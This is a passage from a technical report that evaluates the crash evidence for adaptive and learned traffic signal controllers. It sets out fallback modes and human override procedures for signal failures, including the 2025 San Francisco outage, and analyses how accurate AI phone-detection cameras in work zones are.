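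Suppose the formula predicts 30 crashes in the three years before an intersection gets adaptive signals, but 45 happen. With an overdispersion of 0.1, the prediction's weight is 1/(1 + 0.1 × 30), or 0.25, and the expected count is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 45, or 41.25. If 36 crashes happen in the next three years, the CMF is 36/41.25, or about 0.87. Dividing 36 by 45 instead gives 0.80, so more than a third of the apparent 20% reduction was regression to the mean.

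This calculation assumes that the two periods have the same length and traffic. Otherwise, researchers multiply the expected count by the ratio of the formula's predictions for the two periods. If traffic growth raises the prediction from 30 to 33, the expected count becomes 45.4 and the CMF about 0.79.

There is also a small-sample correction. The expected count is itself an estimate, and dividing by an uncertain number makes the CMF slightly too high on average. The correction is

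$$\text{CMF} = \frac{36/E}{1 + \text{Var}(E)/E^2} \qquad\qquad \text{Var}(E) = (1-w)E$$

In the example, the variance is 30.9, which lowers the CMF from 0.87 to 0.86. That change is small compared with the standard error of about 0.18. Values from roughly 0.5 to 1.2 are plausible, so data from one intersection can't show whether the signals helped.

Publications define the overdispersion in two ways, which are easy to confuse when checking a consultant's spreadsheet. Jin and colleagues use the inverse, which would be 10 in this example. Putting 0.1 into their version of the formula would give a weight of 0.003 and a result almost exactly equal to the naive 0.80.

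The method's accuracy depends on its prediction formula. Jin and colleagues tested several formulas on 24 South Carolina intersections that never had adaptive signals. They pretended that a treatment had started in 2015, so the correct result was no effect. The versions that came closest included a trend over the years and used full Bayes, a related method that also allows for uncertainty in the prediction formula. An agency can ask its evaluator to run the same check, which requires only crash records from untreated intersections.

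### How many crashes a study needs

Crash counts vary by chance, and the standard error of a count is about its square root. If an intersection group has $N$ crashes before the change and about the same number after, the standard error of the ratio is roughly $\sqrt{2/N}$. For a 10% change to equal two standard errors,

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}} = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = 800$$

The Florida intersections that Kitali studied averaged about eight injury crashes each per year before they got adaptive signals. At that rate, recording 800 crashes in each period would take 33 intersections, observed for three years before installation and three years after. Few cities install that many adaptive signals at once.

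Even that is a minimum, because with 800 crashes a real 10% reduction would reach two standard errors only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take nearly twice as many crashes, and comparison sites add further random variation. Studies of quieter roads need many more intersections, about 120 if each has 2.2 injury crashes a year, the average in one set of Virginia data. Fatal crashes are too rare to study this way. At 0.05 per intersection per year, detecting a 10% change over three years would take more than 5,000 intersections.

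### The federal study of three states

The Federal Highway Administration's *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2021) gives separate results for Florida, Texas and Virginia. In the table, an asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 95% level, and injury crashes include fatal ones.

| State | System | Treated intersections | Comparison intersections | All crashes | Injury | Rear-end | Angle |
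|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | InSync | 45 | 42 | 1.045 | 1.039 | 1.003 | 1.207* |
| Texas | ACS Lite | 25 | None | 1.000 | 1.105 | 0.560* | 1.028 |
| Virginia | InSync | 68 | None | 0.867 | 0.642* | 1.020 | 0.604* |

Safety improved in Virginia, while Florida and Texas had no clear change in total or injury crashes. Rear-end crashes fell sharply only in Texas, although the summary reports the large fall for both Florida and Texas.

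The Florida study had the best design of the three. Its comparison intersections got adaptive signals in 2017, just after the crash data ended. Because agencies had chosen them for the same treatment, they were more like the treated intersections than sites nobody considered suitable would have been. The table gives the empirical Bayes results. In a full Bayes analysis, the increase in angle crashes (side impacts, typically between vehicles on crossing paths) was 24% and no longer statistically significant. The range for all crashes was 0.92 to 1.17, where 1 means no change, so the Florida data are consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

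The researchers in Virginia had no comparison sites, so they fitted a trend to each intersection's own history and looked for an abrupt drop after installation. At 50 of the 68 intersections, they had only one year of data after the change. Anything else that reduced injury crashes in Virginia that year would count as an effect of the signals. The total reduction of 13.3% is significant only at the weaker 90% level. The summary describes the 36% reduction as a drop in "fatal and severe crashes", but the analysis covered all injury crashes, including those with only a possible injury.

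An earlier empirical Bayes study of 47 Virginia intersections, by Ma and colleagues, makes the state's result harder to interpret. They found that total crashes fell by 17%, mainly because there were fewer crashes without injuries. Injury crashes fell by 8%, which was not statistically significant. In the Federal Highway Administration's own analysis, which it presents alongside a review of this study, injury crashes fell a lot and damage-only crashes didn't fall. The two studies cover the same years in the same state, so the difference probably comes from the choice of sites and the method.

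The Texas figure of 44% fewer rear-end crashes also calls for caution. It measures a one-time drop from a trend in which rear-end crashes rose by about 16% a year. At that rate, they would return to their old level within four years. The researchers had only two full years of data from before the 2012 installation, so most of the evidence for the trend comes from after it. Rear-end crashes made up just 12% of all crashes in the Texas data, compared with more than half in Florida and Virginia, so Texas may classify them differently.

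The study estimates that adaptive signals return $65.56 for every dollar spent if they cut crashes by 13.3%, and $25.46 if they don't cut crashes at all. The second figure is based on an assumed drop in delay from 45 to 28 seconds per vehicle. A high benefit-cost ratio for adaptive signals can therefore come entirely from time savings and isn't evidence that they improve safety.

### The Florida results presented in 2025

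In December 2025, Kitali presented more favourable results for 42 intersections in Orange and Seminole counties, Florida, with 47 others for comparison. Kodi, Kitali and colleagues had already published the same estimates in 2022, in *Safety Evaluation of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology Using an Empirical Bayes Approach*, and the crash data end in 2018. The federal study also used intersections in Orange County, so the two studies may share some intersections.

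The crash modification factor (CMF) for all crashes was 0.948, a 5.2% reduction. Rear-end crashes fell by 12.2% and injury crashes by 4.2%, while the 2.1% fall in angle crashes was not statistically significant.

The slides also give raw averages, which are hard to reconcile with these estimates, and don't explain the difference. Crashes at the treated intersections fell from 32.7 a year to 20.1, or 39%, while they rose slightly at the comparison sites. A CMF of 0.948 implies that the researchers expected about 21 crashes a year without adaptive signals, a third below the earlier average. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain such a large gap, because the treated intersections had fewer crashes beforehand than the comparison sites did. The mix of sites may account for some of it, since intersections with a long before period count more in the before average and less in the after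 average.

The reported precision is also doubtful. The slides give a standard error of 0.003 for all crashes. The averages imply about 2,600 crashes after installation, and chance variation alone produces a standard error of about 0.019 for a count of that size. Allowing for chance in both periods gives a plausible range of roughly 0.90 to 0.99 for all crashes and 0.87 to 1.05 for injury crashes. On this calculation, chance is unlikely to explain the reduction in rear-end crashes, but it could explain the reduction in injury crashes.

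The effect of adaptive signals on crashes seems to depend on traffic volume. Intersections with fewer than 44,000 vehicles a day had no reduction in total crashes (a CMF of 1.002), while busier ones had a CMF of 0.836. Injury crashes showed the opposite pattern, falling by 11% at the quieter intersections and 6% at the busier ones. Both reductions are larger than the 4.2% for all 42 intersections together, although an overall figure should lie between the figures for its two parts. This may have happened because the researchers fitted a separate prediction formula for each group. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 44,000-vehicle threshold is too uncertain to use for choosing sites.

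Results from other places mostly range from no clear change to a reduction. Jin and colleagues studied 65 South Carolina intersections with one type of adaptive system and found fewer total, injury and angle crashes at most of them. In Michigan, a comparison of 498 intersections with and without SCATS found 19% fewer angle crashes but more minor injuries. The federal review gives a 34% reduction in crashes at 41 Pennsylvania intersections, from a 2016 analysis, while Kitali's slides give 13%, from a later analysis of what appear to be the same intersections. The gap suggests that the estimated reduction can depend as much on the method of analysis as on the signals.

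It is also unclear whether the effect lasts. When Kitali and her colleagues looked only at intersections with a longer period of data after the adaptive signals were installed, the reduction in total crashes shrank to 1.9%. But *Crash modification factors for adaptive traffic signal control* (Tang, Gayah and Donnell, 2020) found that the effect did not change from year to year.

Studies of near-collisions, or conflicts, are also inconclusive. At two intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, conflicts became 16 to 69% more frequent after adaptive control began, depending on the road. In Doha, Nader Nezhad and Mohammed report 15 to 20% fewer conflicts, but this came from adding safety rules to a network that was already adaptive.

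### Six roads that engineers retimed

In 2026, the National Academies published CMFs for automated traffic signal performance measures, a monitoring tool. The signal controller logs every detector call and every change of the lights, and software turns the log into reports on measures such as the share of cars that arrive on green. Engineers read the reports and decide whether to change the timings. Readers could easily mistake these CMFs for evidence about adaptive control, but the software does not change the timings itself.

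Researchers compared crashes on six main roads before and after engineers began using these reports to manage the roads. The results are still relevant to adaptive and learned controllers, which change many of the same settings far more often. The table gives the CMFs, with standard errors in brackets for all crashes.

| Road | State | All crashes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 29 | Virginia | 0.80 (0.12) | 0.61 |
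| SR 650 | Virginia | 0.93 (0.16) | 0.95 |
| SR 71 | Utah | 0.99 (0.14) | 0.97 |
| SR 266 | Utah | 1.22 (0.07) | 1.08 |
| SR 8, northern section | Georgia | 1.33 (0.18) | 1.28 |
| SR 8, southern section | Georgia | 1.34 (0.16) | 1.22 |

The results vary more than chance would produce. The researchers looked for an explanation in speed limits, road layout, cycle lengths and changes in signal operation, but didn't find one. They noticed only that the results varied with the agency that ran the road.

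The best result, on US 29, is weak. Its standard error is large enough that the true effect could plausibly be zero. The researchers also calculated it without a comparison road, because crashes on the one they had planned to use had not followed the same trend as those on US 29 in earlier years. Crashes on the planned comparison road fell by 32% without the monitoring tool, while those on US 29 fell by 28% with it. On both Virginia roads, only about 3% of crashes were recorded as possible injuries, compared with 17 to 23% on the other roads, so the Virginia injury figures may not be reliable.

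The increases are also uncertain. All the after periods fall between 2020 and 2023, when the pandemic had changed how much people drove, and perhaps how they drove. On the southern section of SR 8, traffic fell sharply, and the researchers assumed that crashes should have fallen in proportion. Without that adjustment, the same counts still give a CMF of about 1.24. Utah raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash from $1,000 to $2,500 in 2019, so the researchers had to estimate how many minor crashes were missing from the records. Combining injury crashes from all six roads gives a CMF of 1.105 with a standard error of 0.07, an increase that could be due to chance.

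Retiming could plausibly raise crashes in several ways, though the study doesn't show that any of them occurred on these roads. Better coordination reduces stops but can also raise drivers' speed. Shorter cycles reduce waiting but make the signal change more often. Cutting the cycle from 90 seconds to 60 raises the number of yellows on the main road from 40 to 60 an hour, and at each one approaching drivers have to decide whether to stop. Where left turns always had their own phase, an engineer may also let drivers turn through gaps in oncoming traffic at quiet times. This saves time but brings back the conflict between turning and oncoming traffic.

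In a second part of the project, the researchers compared intersections with different timings. Injury crashes were more frequent on approaches where more drivers entered on yellow or where queues often failed to clear in one green, according to the National Academies. Crashes were less frequent where more cars arrived on green. Retiming that reduces stops and clears queues could therefore improve safety, while retiming that ends greens more often could worsen it. A single retiming may do both, which is one reason to measure crashes as well as delay afterward.

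### The San Anselmo trial

Trials of newer "AI" controllers on real streets have so far reported mainly on delay. San Anselmo, a small town north of San Francisco, installed one in August 2025 at the Hub, the busiest intersection in Marin County. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), sensors track vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and the software simulates upcoming traffic as often as ten times a second. It then chooses the best timing from a set of allowed plans. This fits the definition of adaptive control, but the description doesn't show that the decision rule came from training, so the system may not be a learned controller.

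According to the federal summary, the system cut time spent in traffic at the Hub by about 30%, or 91 hours in total. Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?* reports that the vendor, Roundabout Technologies, did the initial analysis and that the 30% refers to waiting times at peak hours. The town's assistant public works director called the data imperfect, and the town is redoing its traffic study to make the comparison "apples to apples". The public works director put the saving at more than 90 hours a day for 65,000 vehicles, or about five seconds per vehicle.

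Neither account gives any crash or near-collision figures. Crash counts from the Hub alone would not have helped much, because an intersection with eight injury crashes a year would need 100 years of data in each period to show a 10% change. The town has a $250,000 grant to extend the system to all 12 of its signals. Even if each had eight injury crashes a year, three years of data could show only a change of about 17% or more, and a small town's signals probably have fewer crashes than that. Once all 12 have the system, there will be no untreated signals in town for comparison.

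Google's Project Green Light, which recommends signal timings for agencies to apply, has the same gap in crash evidence. The City of Boston reports 21 to 24% less delay at two locations it retimed on Google's advice, along with fewer stops and lower fuel use. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, a researcher named Liu discounts even the time savings from his own retiming tool in Birmingham, Michigan, because the town's fixed-time plans were out of date.

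### Whether the results apply to learned controllers

None of the crash studies described here tested a learned controller. A vendor may argue that its product should do at least as well as InSync or SCATS because it reduces delay more. The argument has some merit, because rear-end crashes seem to fall in some places when adaptive signals reduce stops, and a learned controller that reduces stops could have the same effect. The most obvious dangers are also the same with either kind of controller if the cabinet enforces the same clearance intervals.

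Conventional systems mostly adjust timings within a familiar pattern. South Carolina's changes the cycle length, the splits and the offsets, but not the order of the phases. A learned controller may change the order too, and it may end greens more often or raise speeds, as retiming can. Its effect on crashes therefore depends on how it reduces delay, which an average delay figure doesn't show.

A stronger objection is that the results for conventional systems don't carry over from one state to another. In the same federal study, InSync had a CMF of 0.867 in Virginia and 1.045 in Florida. Kitali lists transferability within Florida and to other states as untested. If the crash effect of one product is this uncertain in a new place, there is little basis for applying it to a different kind of controller. An agency planning to buy a learned controller should assume no crash reduction in its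 budget case and treat an increase as a real possibility until it has its own data.

An agency can make its crash data more useful by planning the installation around the comparison. If 40 intersections are due to get the controller, the agency can randomly choose 20 to get it first and leave the rest on their current timings for three years. The two groups then differ only by chance, which removes most of the problem with regression to the mean. Agencies with too few intersections can pool their results. Jin and colleagues excluded the installation year and any crashes that followed other changes, such as an added signal phase. To do the same, an agency needs a dated record of all such work.

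The agency should also log stops, speeds and the number of yellow lights per hour, because these can change within weeks and may explain a later change in crashes. Finally, it needs the date of every software update. If the vendor retrains the controller twice a year, three years of crash data cover about six versions of it, and the average crash rate may not describe the latest one.

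## Keeping human control and a safe fallback at signals

Crash data take years to collect, but an agency may have only a minute or two to stop a faulty signal from putting people at risk. It needs fallback modes that start automatically and staff who can override the timing software. A city with 500 signals, 90-second cycles and four phase changes per cycle has 80,000 phase changes an hour, or about 22 a second, which is more than any operator can review.

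### Four kinds of human control

A vendor who promises that "a human stays in control" may mean any of four jobs, which differ in speed and in the failures they catch. The times below are rough estimates for a well-staffed agency.

| Job | Who does it | Time needed | Can catch | Will miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the timing policy in advance | The agency's traffic engineers | Days or weeks | A missing maximum wait; a turn too dangerous to allow | Equipment that breaks later |
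| Supervising from a traffic centre | Operators on shift | 2 to 15 minutes | Growing queues; many signals failing together | A single bad phase change |
| Switching to a stored plan | An authorised operator, or a technician at the cabinet | Under a minute for the command, then a cycle or more | Bad decisions by the software; bad traffic data | Failed lamps or power; errors in the stored plan |
| Manual control on site | Police, traffic officers or technicians | 15 to 60 minutes, mostly travel | Dark signals; blocked intersections | Anything that happens before they arrive |

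Advance approval is the only one of the four jobs that affects every phase change, because the signal controller applies the approved limits each time. The other three deal with faults that last long enough for someone to notice.

Switching to a stored plan is quick, but an operator who has to wake an engineer first loses most of that advantage. The agency can let any operator on shift turn the timing software off but require an engineer's approval to turn it back on. An unnecessary switch adds some delay, which is less serious than leaving people stranded at a red light, as can happen when an operator switches too late.

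### The fallback ladder

When part of the system fails, the signal should move to a simpler mode that doesn't depend on that part. The thresholds in this table are illustrative. A conventional adaptive system would start from its own normal mode instead of learned control, but the lower steps would be the same.

| Mode | Trigger for entering it | Condition for leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned control | An engineer's approval, after the tests described earlier | Any trigger below |
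| Actuated control | No valid request from the software for 10 seconds, repeated requests that break a limit, or an operator's command | Connection and requests normal for 15 minutes, and an engineer approves |
| Stored time-of-day plan | A detector fails, or its data are implausible | Someone has compared the detector with the street, and its counts are plausible for 15 minutes |
| Flashing operation | The conflict monitor senses a fault, the controller fails, or someone uses the manual switch | A technician has found and repaired the fault |
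| Dark signal | Mains power fails and any battery runs out | Power is stable; the signal flashes red before normal operation resumes |

If a camera fails, the signal should skip actuated control, which uses the same detectors as the timing software, and go straight to the stored plan. This plan has to serve every vehicle phase and every walk signal in each cycle, without waiting for a request from a detector or push button. It also needs a correct clock and reasonably recent traffic counts.

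Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 design by Jiang and others that switches from a learned controller to a fixed cycle when the traffic data are poor. They also note that controllers using a more complex description of traffic are more sensitive to sensor failures.

The 15-minute conditions prevent repeated switching. If a connection failed for 15 seconds every two minutes, a signal without such a condition could switch out of learned control 30 times an hour.

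### The risks of flashing operation

When a signal shows conflicting greens, drivers on both roads may enter at full speed. Flashing operation removes the greens, and it works even when the computer has failed. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires an independent flasher that keeps running if someone removes the controller, the conflict monitor or both.

The change to flashing red can itself be dangerous. Scheduled changes must include a yellow, but a conflict monitor or a manual switch may start the flashing at any time. A driver going 45 mph can therefore be 200 feet from the stop line when the green turns straight to flashing red, but a comfortable stop takes 284 feet. Pedestrians also lose their walk signal.

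Drivers then have to work out whose turn it is. *Observation and Analysis of Driver Behavior at Intersections in Malfunction Flash Mode* (Truong, 2008) summarises earlier fieldwork at Georgia Tech by Bansen. At two intersections with flashing red on every approach, 87% of main-road drivers going straight stopped when a side-street vehicle was present, and 73% stopped when there was none. Flashing red may be no worse than an ordinary stop sign, which many drivers also roll through, but about one in eight of these drivers failed to stop when another vehicle was there.

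Flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side street cause a different problem, because side-street drivers can't tell which colour the cross traffic has. In a 1993 survey that Truong cites, 41% of drivers thought the cross traffic would stop, and another 41% didn't know. Where the side street carried more than 500 vehicles an hour, generally 40 to 60% of main-road drivers stopped at the flashing yellow, though it doesn't require them to. A side-street driver who sees several cars stop may pull out in front of one that doesn't.

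Truong recommends flashing red in every direction, and *Flashing Operation*, from the Texas transportation department (TxDOT), calls for it after a malfunction. But *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of downtown Austin in which flashing red at only a few intersections raised total delay by more than 400%.

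The crash evidence comes from signals scheduled to flash late at night, yellow for one road and red for the other. In *Safety Evaluation Of Discontinuing Late-Night Flash Operations at Signalized Intersections*, Lan and Srinivasan (2013) studied 57 North Carolina intersections that returned to normal operation at night. The crash modification factor for those hours was 0.52 for all crashes and 0.47 for injury and fatal crashes, so flashing was associated with almost twice as many total crashes as normal operation.

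Some of these intersections may have changed because of their crash history, so the researchers corrected for regression to the mean. They had no night-time traffic counts. The ratio may also be quite different for a malfunction, which can happen at rush hour, when drivers don't expect it. Still, the finding is a good reason to use flashing only until a technician arrives, rather than leave it running all weekend.

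### A frozen camera feed

Suppose the camera on a side street freezes at 5:00 p.m., just after the last car has left. The software still receives pictures, so a connection check finds no fault, but they all show an empty road. The side street's last green ended at 4:59:45, and a car arrives every 15 seconds on average.

At 5:00:10, the first car arrives but the controller gets no call, so a maximum-wait timer that starts with a call never starts. A check for identical frames can detect the failure by 5:00:30, because live video nearly always changes slightly between frames. The signal then switches to its stored plan, and the side street gets a green by about 5:02.

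Without a frame check, a 120-second limit on the gap between greens still brings a green at 5:01:45. But the camera shows no cars, so the green ends at its 10-second minimum, after about five cars have left. Nearly nine arrive in each 130-second cycle, so the queue grows by about 100 cars an hour. The gap limit prevents an endless red, but clearing the queue requires a plan with longer greens.

Without either safeguard, the cars wait until a driver runs the red light or someone phones to complain. If the camera image froze at 5:00 and a complaint reaches the traffic centre at 5:12, the operator may see an empty street on the screen and conclude that the caller is wrong. A clock in the picture would reveal the fault if the operator noticed it had stopped. Counts from a detector further along the road would provide an independent check.

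### A lost connection to the cloud

If a cloud service controlling 40 signals fails at 8:00 on a weekday morning, cabinets that depend on a central system for their timings, as in SCOOT and SCATS, have to run on whatever timings they have stored.

At 8:00:10, after ten seconds without a valid message, each cabinet switches to actuated control using its own detectors. The timer that triggers the switch has to be in the cabinet, because a command from the traffic centre might depend on the same failed connection. By 8:01, the operator should have one alarm for the cloud service instead of 40 separate alarms for the signals.

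By 8:05, the greens along the main road may no longer line up, so drivers start to get more red lights. If the centre has a separate connection to the cabinets, the operator can switch them to the stored rush-hour plan, which coordinates the signals as long as their clocks agree.

The cloud connection returns at 8:20, fails again at 8:23 and comes back at 8:25. Under the 15-minute condition, an engineer can restore learned control at 8:40 at the earliest. Meanwhile, the cabinets should discard any requests that arrive late, since a request based on the queues at 8:00 is useless at 8:25.

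A slow connection is harder to detect than a dead one because messages keep arriving. Each request therefore needs a time stamp, and the cabinet should reject any request more than a few seconds old.

### A citywide power failure

The flasher needs electricity too, so a signal without a battery goes dark as soon as the power fails. A battery can keep the signal running for a few hours, depending on the battery's size and the load.

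If a traffic centre loses contact with a whole district, an operator should ask the power utility within five minutes how long the outage may last. Within 15 minutes, officers and generators should be on their way to intersections on a list made in advance. An agency with 30 traffic officers split over two shifts can cover only seven large intersections at a time if each needs two officers, so the list should be in order of priority.

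San Francisco had to do this in December 2025. A substation fire shortly after 1 p.m. on Saturday, December 20, led to an outage that affected about 125,000 customers at its peak, or a third of the city, according to KTVU's *Power restored to much of San Francisco* (2025). The utility, PG&E, announced at about 4 p.m. that the grid was stable, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. But it later said the last customers would have power by 6 a.m. on Tuesday.

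The city told drivers to treat intersections with failed signals as four-way stops. At about 9 p.m. the mayor said more officers would be at intersections, according to CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power* (2025). *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025), by the city's transportation agency, SFMTA, describes parking control officers directing traffic in shifts until Monday, in the dark and rain. Signal staff used generators to restore power at several complex intersections and stayed to monitor them.

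Driverless taxis added to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests created a backlog, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, cites Waymo's count of 1,593 stops of more than two minutes by 829 cars in the outage area. In 96% of these cases, staff did not have to retrieve the car. One disabled car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city received 42 separate reports of problems with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Many but not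 all of the reports mention traffic lights.

Neither Waymo nor SFMTA reports how many crashes happened at dark signals or how many drivers failed to stop, so the outage is useful evidence about congestion and emergency access but not about crash risk. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Traffic lights out?*, a reader said she was surprised how many drivers went straight through dark signals, but that is one person's impression.

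The return of power is another risk, because a driver may suddenly have both a green light and a temporary stop sign that staff put up during the outage. Applied Information, a vendor, passes on advice to set the cabinet to flashing before unfolding the signs, so that every approach gets flashing red when the power comes back. Caltrans recommends that a signal leaving flashing red show steady red in all directions for at least six seconds before the main road gets a green.

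### False or tampered traffic data

False traffic data, whether from a fault or tampering, mainly cause delay. Feng and colleagues explain that most of the functions that prevent conflicting greens are in hardware or firmware, which incoming traffic data can't change. *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* (Li, Zhu and Feng, 2025) reports that false detection data increased average delay by 62.5% in experiments on a learned controller. Under conventional actuated control, false data from a single detector can also affect a whole road, because queues spread back to other signals.

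Some false data are physically impossible. Queued cars leave a signal about two seconds apart, or 1,800 an hour in each lane, so a count of 3,000 an hour in one lane must be wrong. The agency can also compare each count with the usual figure for that hour and with the number of cars that reach the next signal. If data fail these checks, the signal should switch to its stored plan, which doesn't use them.

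Subtler errors will get through, but the cabinet's limits on green time and on the gap between greens still keep a side street from waiting indefinitely. To protect those limits, the agency should give each person an individual account with a second login step and allow only a few people to change safety settings. It should cancel accounts on the day an employee or contractor leaves.

### Overreliance and alarm overload

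Human-factors research in aviation and industrial control rooms has long found that people check an automated system less carefully after it has worked well for a while. A traffic operator who has seen six months of good timings may accept a frozen picture of an empty road because it looks normal. Operators also learn to ignore alarms when false ones are frequent.

Suppose a city monitors 1,000 side-street approaches that each average one car every 15 seconds, and raises an alarm whenever an approach has no cars for two minutes. If cars arrive at random, about one in 3,000 two-minute periods will be empty by chance, which gives about ten false alarms an hour across the city. A four-minute rule would give about one every 25 days. Real traffic comes in bunches, so false alarms would be more frequent under both rules, but the difference would still be large. The agency can use both rules. After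 two minutes, the signal automatically gives the side street a green, which causes little delay if the street is empty, and after four minutes the operator gets an alarm.

Staff can also get too many genuine requests. If ten arrive each minute and staff can answer eight, 120 are waiting after an hour, and the newest will wait 15 minutes. Something like this happened to Waymo's confirmation staff in San Francisco. The city's emergency dispatchers then called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold, according to SFMTA. One call lasted 53 minutes.

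None of these people were supervising signals, so the figures can't show how many signals one operator can handle. But they suggest that asking a person to confirm each decision is a poor fallback when hundreds of sites fail together. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. A traffic centre can similarly group alarms by cause and list those about people waiting too long first.

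### A drill to run and time

An agency can test most of this at one intersection on a quiet weekday morning. A traffic officer stays there throughout and stops traffic in all directions before anyone switches the signal to flashing, because it may do so without showing yellow first. Observers with synchronized clocks record the time of each step. Operators know the drill will happen that week, but not when. The targets are illustrative.

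| Test | Timing starts | Timing ends | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | A technician unplugs the cloud connection | Actuated control is running | 15 seconds |
| Frozen camera, automatic response | A still picture of an empty road replaces the live feed | The side street gets a green | 2 minutes |
| Frozen camera, operator's response | The same moment | The operator identifies the camera as the fault | 5 minutes |
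| Stored plan | A supervisor asks for the plan | The plan is running | 3 minutes |
| Call-out | The operator phones the on-call technician | The technician opens the cabinet | 45 minutes |
| Manual flashing | The officer has stopped traffic | Every approach is flashing | 1 minute |
| Vendor's emergency number | Staff dial it at 5:30 p.m. on a Friday | Someone able to fix the fault answers | 5 minutes |

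In the frozen-camera tests, the automatic response must work before the operator can take time to respond. If the side street has no green after two minutes, the officer waves the waiting cars through and the agency records a failure.

A power failure is better suited to a tabletop exercise. SFMTA asked California's regulators to require driverless taxi companies to take part in tabletop exercises, and in on-road exercises when public agencies request them. For signals, the organiser can tell staff at 1 p.m. that a third of the city has lost power, and give them 15 minutes to assign the officers, generators and charged batteries the city really has. The organiser then adds a blocked ambulance, announces that the outage will last until Tuesday, and asks who will take over from the officers at midnight.

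The agency should repeat both exercises with the night shift and with the most experienced technician off duty.

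## Checking work zone cameras before drivers are stopped or fined

Enforcement cameras produce few enough flags for a person to check them before police stop a driver or an agency mails a fine, whereas no operator can review every change of a city's traffic signals. Agencies often cite this check when people worry about software errors. It catches many of them, but a reviewer can judge only what the image and accompanying data show. In England, police took action against drivers who had obeyed the speed limit on the sign, because the camera records contained the wrong limit.

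### From the camera to the court

An offence record consists of a photograph and the data needed to prove the offence, such as the time, place, number plate, speed and speed limit. The table shows each stage a record goes through, from the roadside to an appeal.

| Step | Possible error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Speed measurement | Radar measures a neighbouring vehicle or is out of calibration | Distance travelled between two timed photographs |
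| Image classification | Software mistakes a wallet or a cup for a phone | A person looks at the full-size image |
| Plate reading | One wrong character, or a cloned plate | Make, model and colour on the registration record |
| Posted limit | Camera uses a limit that the sign no longer shows | The sign's own log, or a photograph of the sign at that moment |
| Workers' presence | The crew left before the offence | A time-stamped site log |
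| Human review | Reviewer accepts a wrong flag or rejects a correct one | Test images and a second reviewer |
| Police stop | Officer stops a similar car | Plate and vehicle compared with the photograph |
| Mailed notice | Owner was not driving, or the notice arrives too late | A simple way to name the driver; a deadline for mailing |
| Appeal | Driver has no evidence, or pays to avoid the trouble | Access to the image and the logs |

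The first check compares the radar reading with how far the car moved between two photographs taken half a second apart. A car at 65 mph covers 48 feet in that time. If the radar gives 65 mph but the car moved only 33 feet, the car was traveling at 45 mph and the radar probably measured another vehicle.

Where an offence depends on workers being present, proof of their presence matters. SlashGear's *AI Cameras In This State Are Busting Drivers Who Pick Up Their* describes Arkansas's phone ban as applying in work zones with highway workers. If so, a clear photograph of a phone taken after the workers have left doesn't prove an offence.

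Cancelled cases are a poor measure of camera errors. According to the RAC Foundation's *Speeding offence detection and disposal in England and Wales 2020* (2022), the share of speeding cases that were cancelled ranged from 2% in Wiltshire to 39% in Greater Manchester and Warwickshire. Possible reasons include badly calibrated cameras, but also cloned plates, emergency vehicles on call, late notices and a lack of resources to take cases to court.

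### Why one flag in three can be wrong

Most drivers who pass a phone-detection camera are not holding a phone, so even a low error rate among them can produce many wrong flags. Suppose 20,000 drivers pass, 400 of them (2%) are holding phones, and the software flags 360 of those (90%). If it also flags 1% of the other 19,600 drivers, that adds 196 wrong flags. The precision, or share of flags that are correct, is then 360/556, or about 65%.

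In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of drivers holding phones, $s$ is the share of those drivers the software detects, and $f$ is the share of other drivers it wrongly flags. The table keeps $s$ at 90% and changes the other two.

| Drivers holding phones | Other drivers wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
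| 2% | 1% | 360 | 196 | 65% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 360 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 90 | 199 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 90 | 20 | 82% |

As with pedestrian detectors, overall accuracy is misleading. In the first row, the software classifies 98.8% of drivers correctly, yet more than a third of its flags are wrong. A buyer needs to know the share of flags that are correct (the precision) and the share of innocent drivers who are flagged, both measured on a road like the one it will monitor.

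Precision also falls when fewer drivers use their phones. If warning signs cut phone use from 2% of drivers to 0.5%, precision drops from 65% to 31% with the same software. An agency therefore can't keep using a precision figure from the programme's first month, or use one from a road where phone use is more common.

### Arkansas's phone cameras

The Arkansas Department of Transportation (ARDOT) began using speed cameras in interstate work zones in August 2023. In January 2026, it announced that the cameras would also start detecting handheld devices by the middle of that month (NEA Report, *Arkansas Work Zone Cameras Now Able to Detect Handheld Device Usage*, 2026). ARDOT spokesman Dave Parker said the department had three cameras and had upgraded two of them with AI (KUAF, *ArDOT uses AI cameras to spot cell phone use in work zones*, 2026). Each camera system cost $200,000, according to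 America's Transportation Awards' *Arkansas Department of Transportation’s Handheld Device Detection Cameras in Work Zones*.

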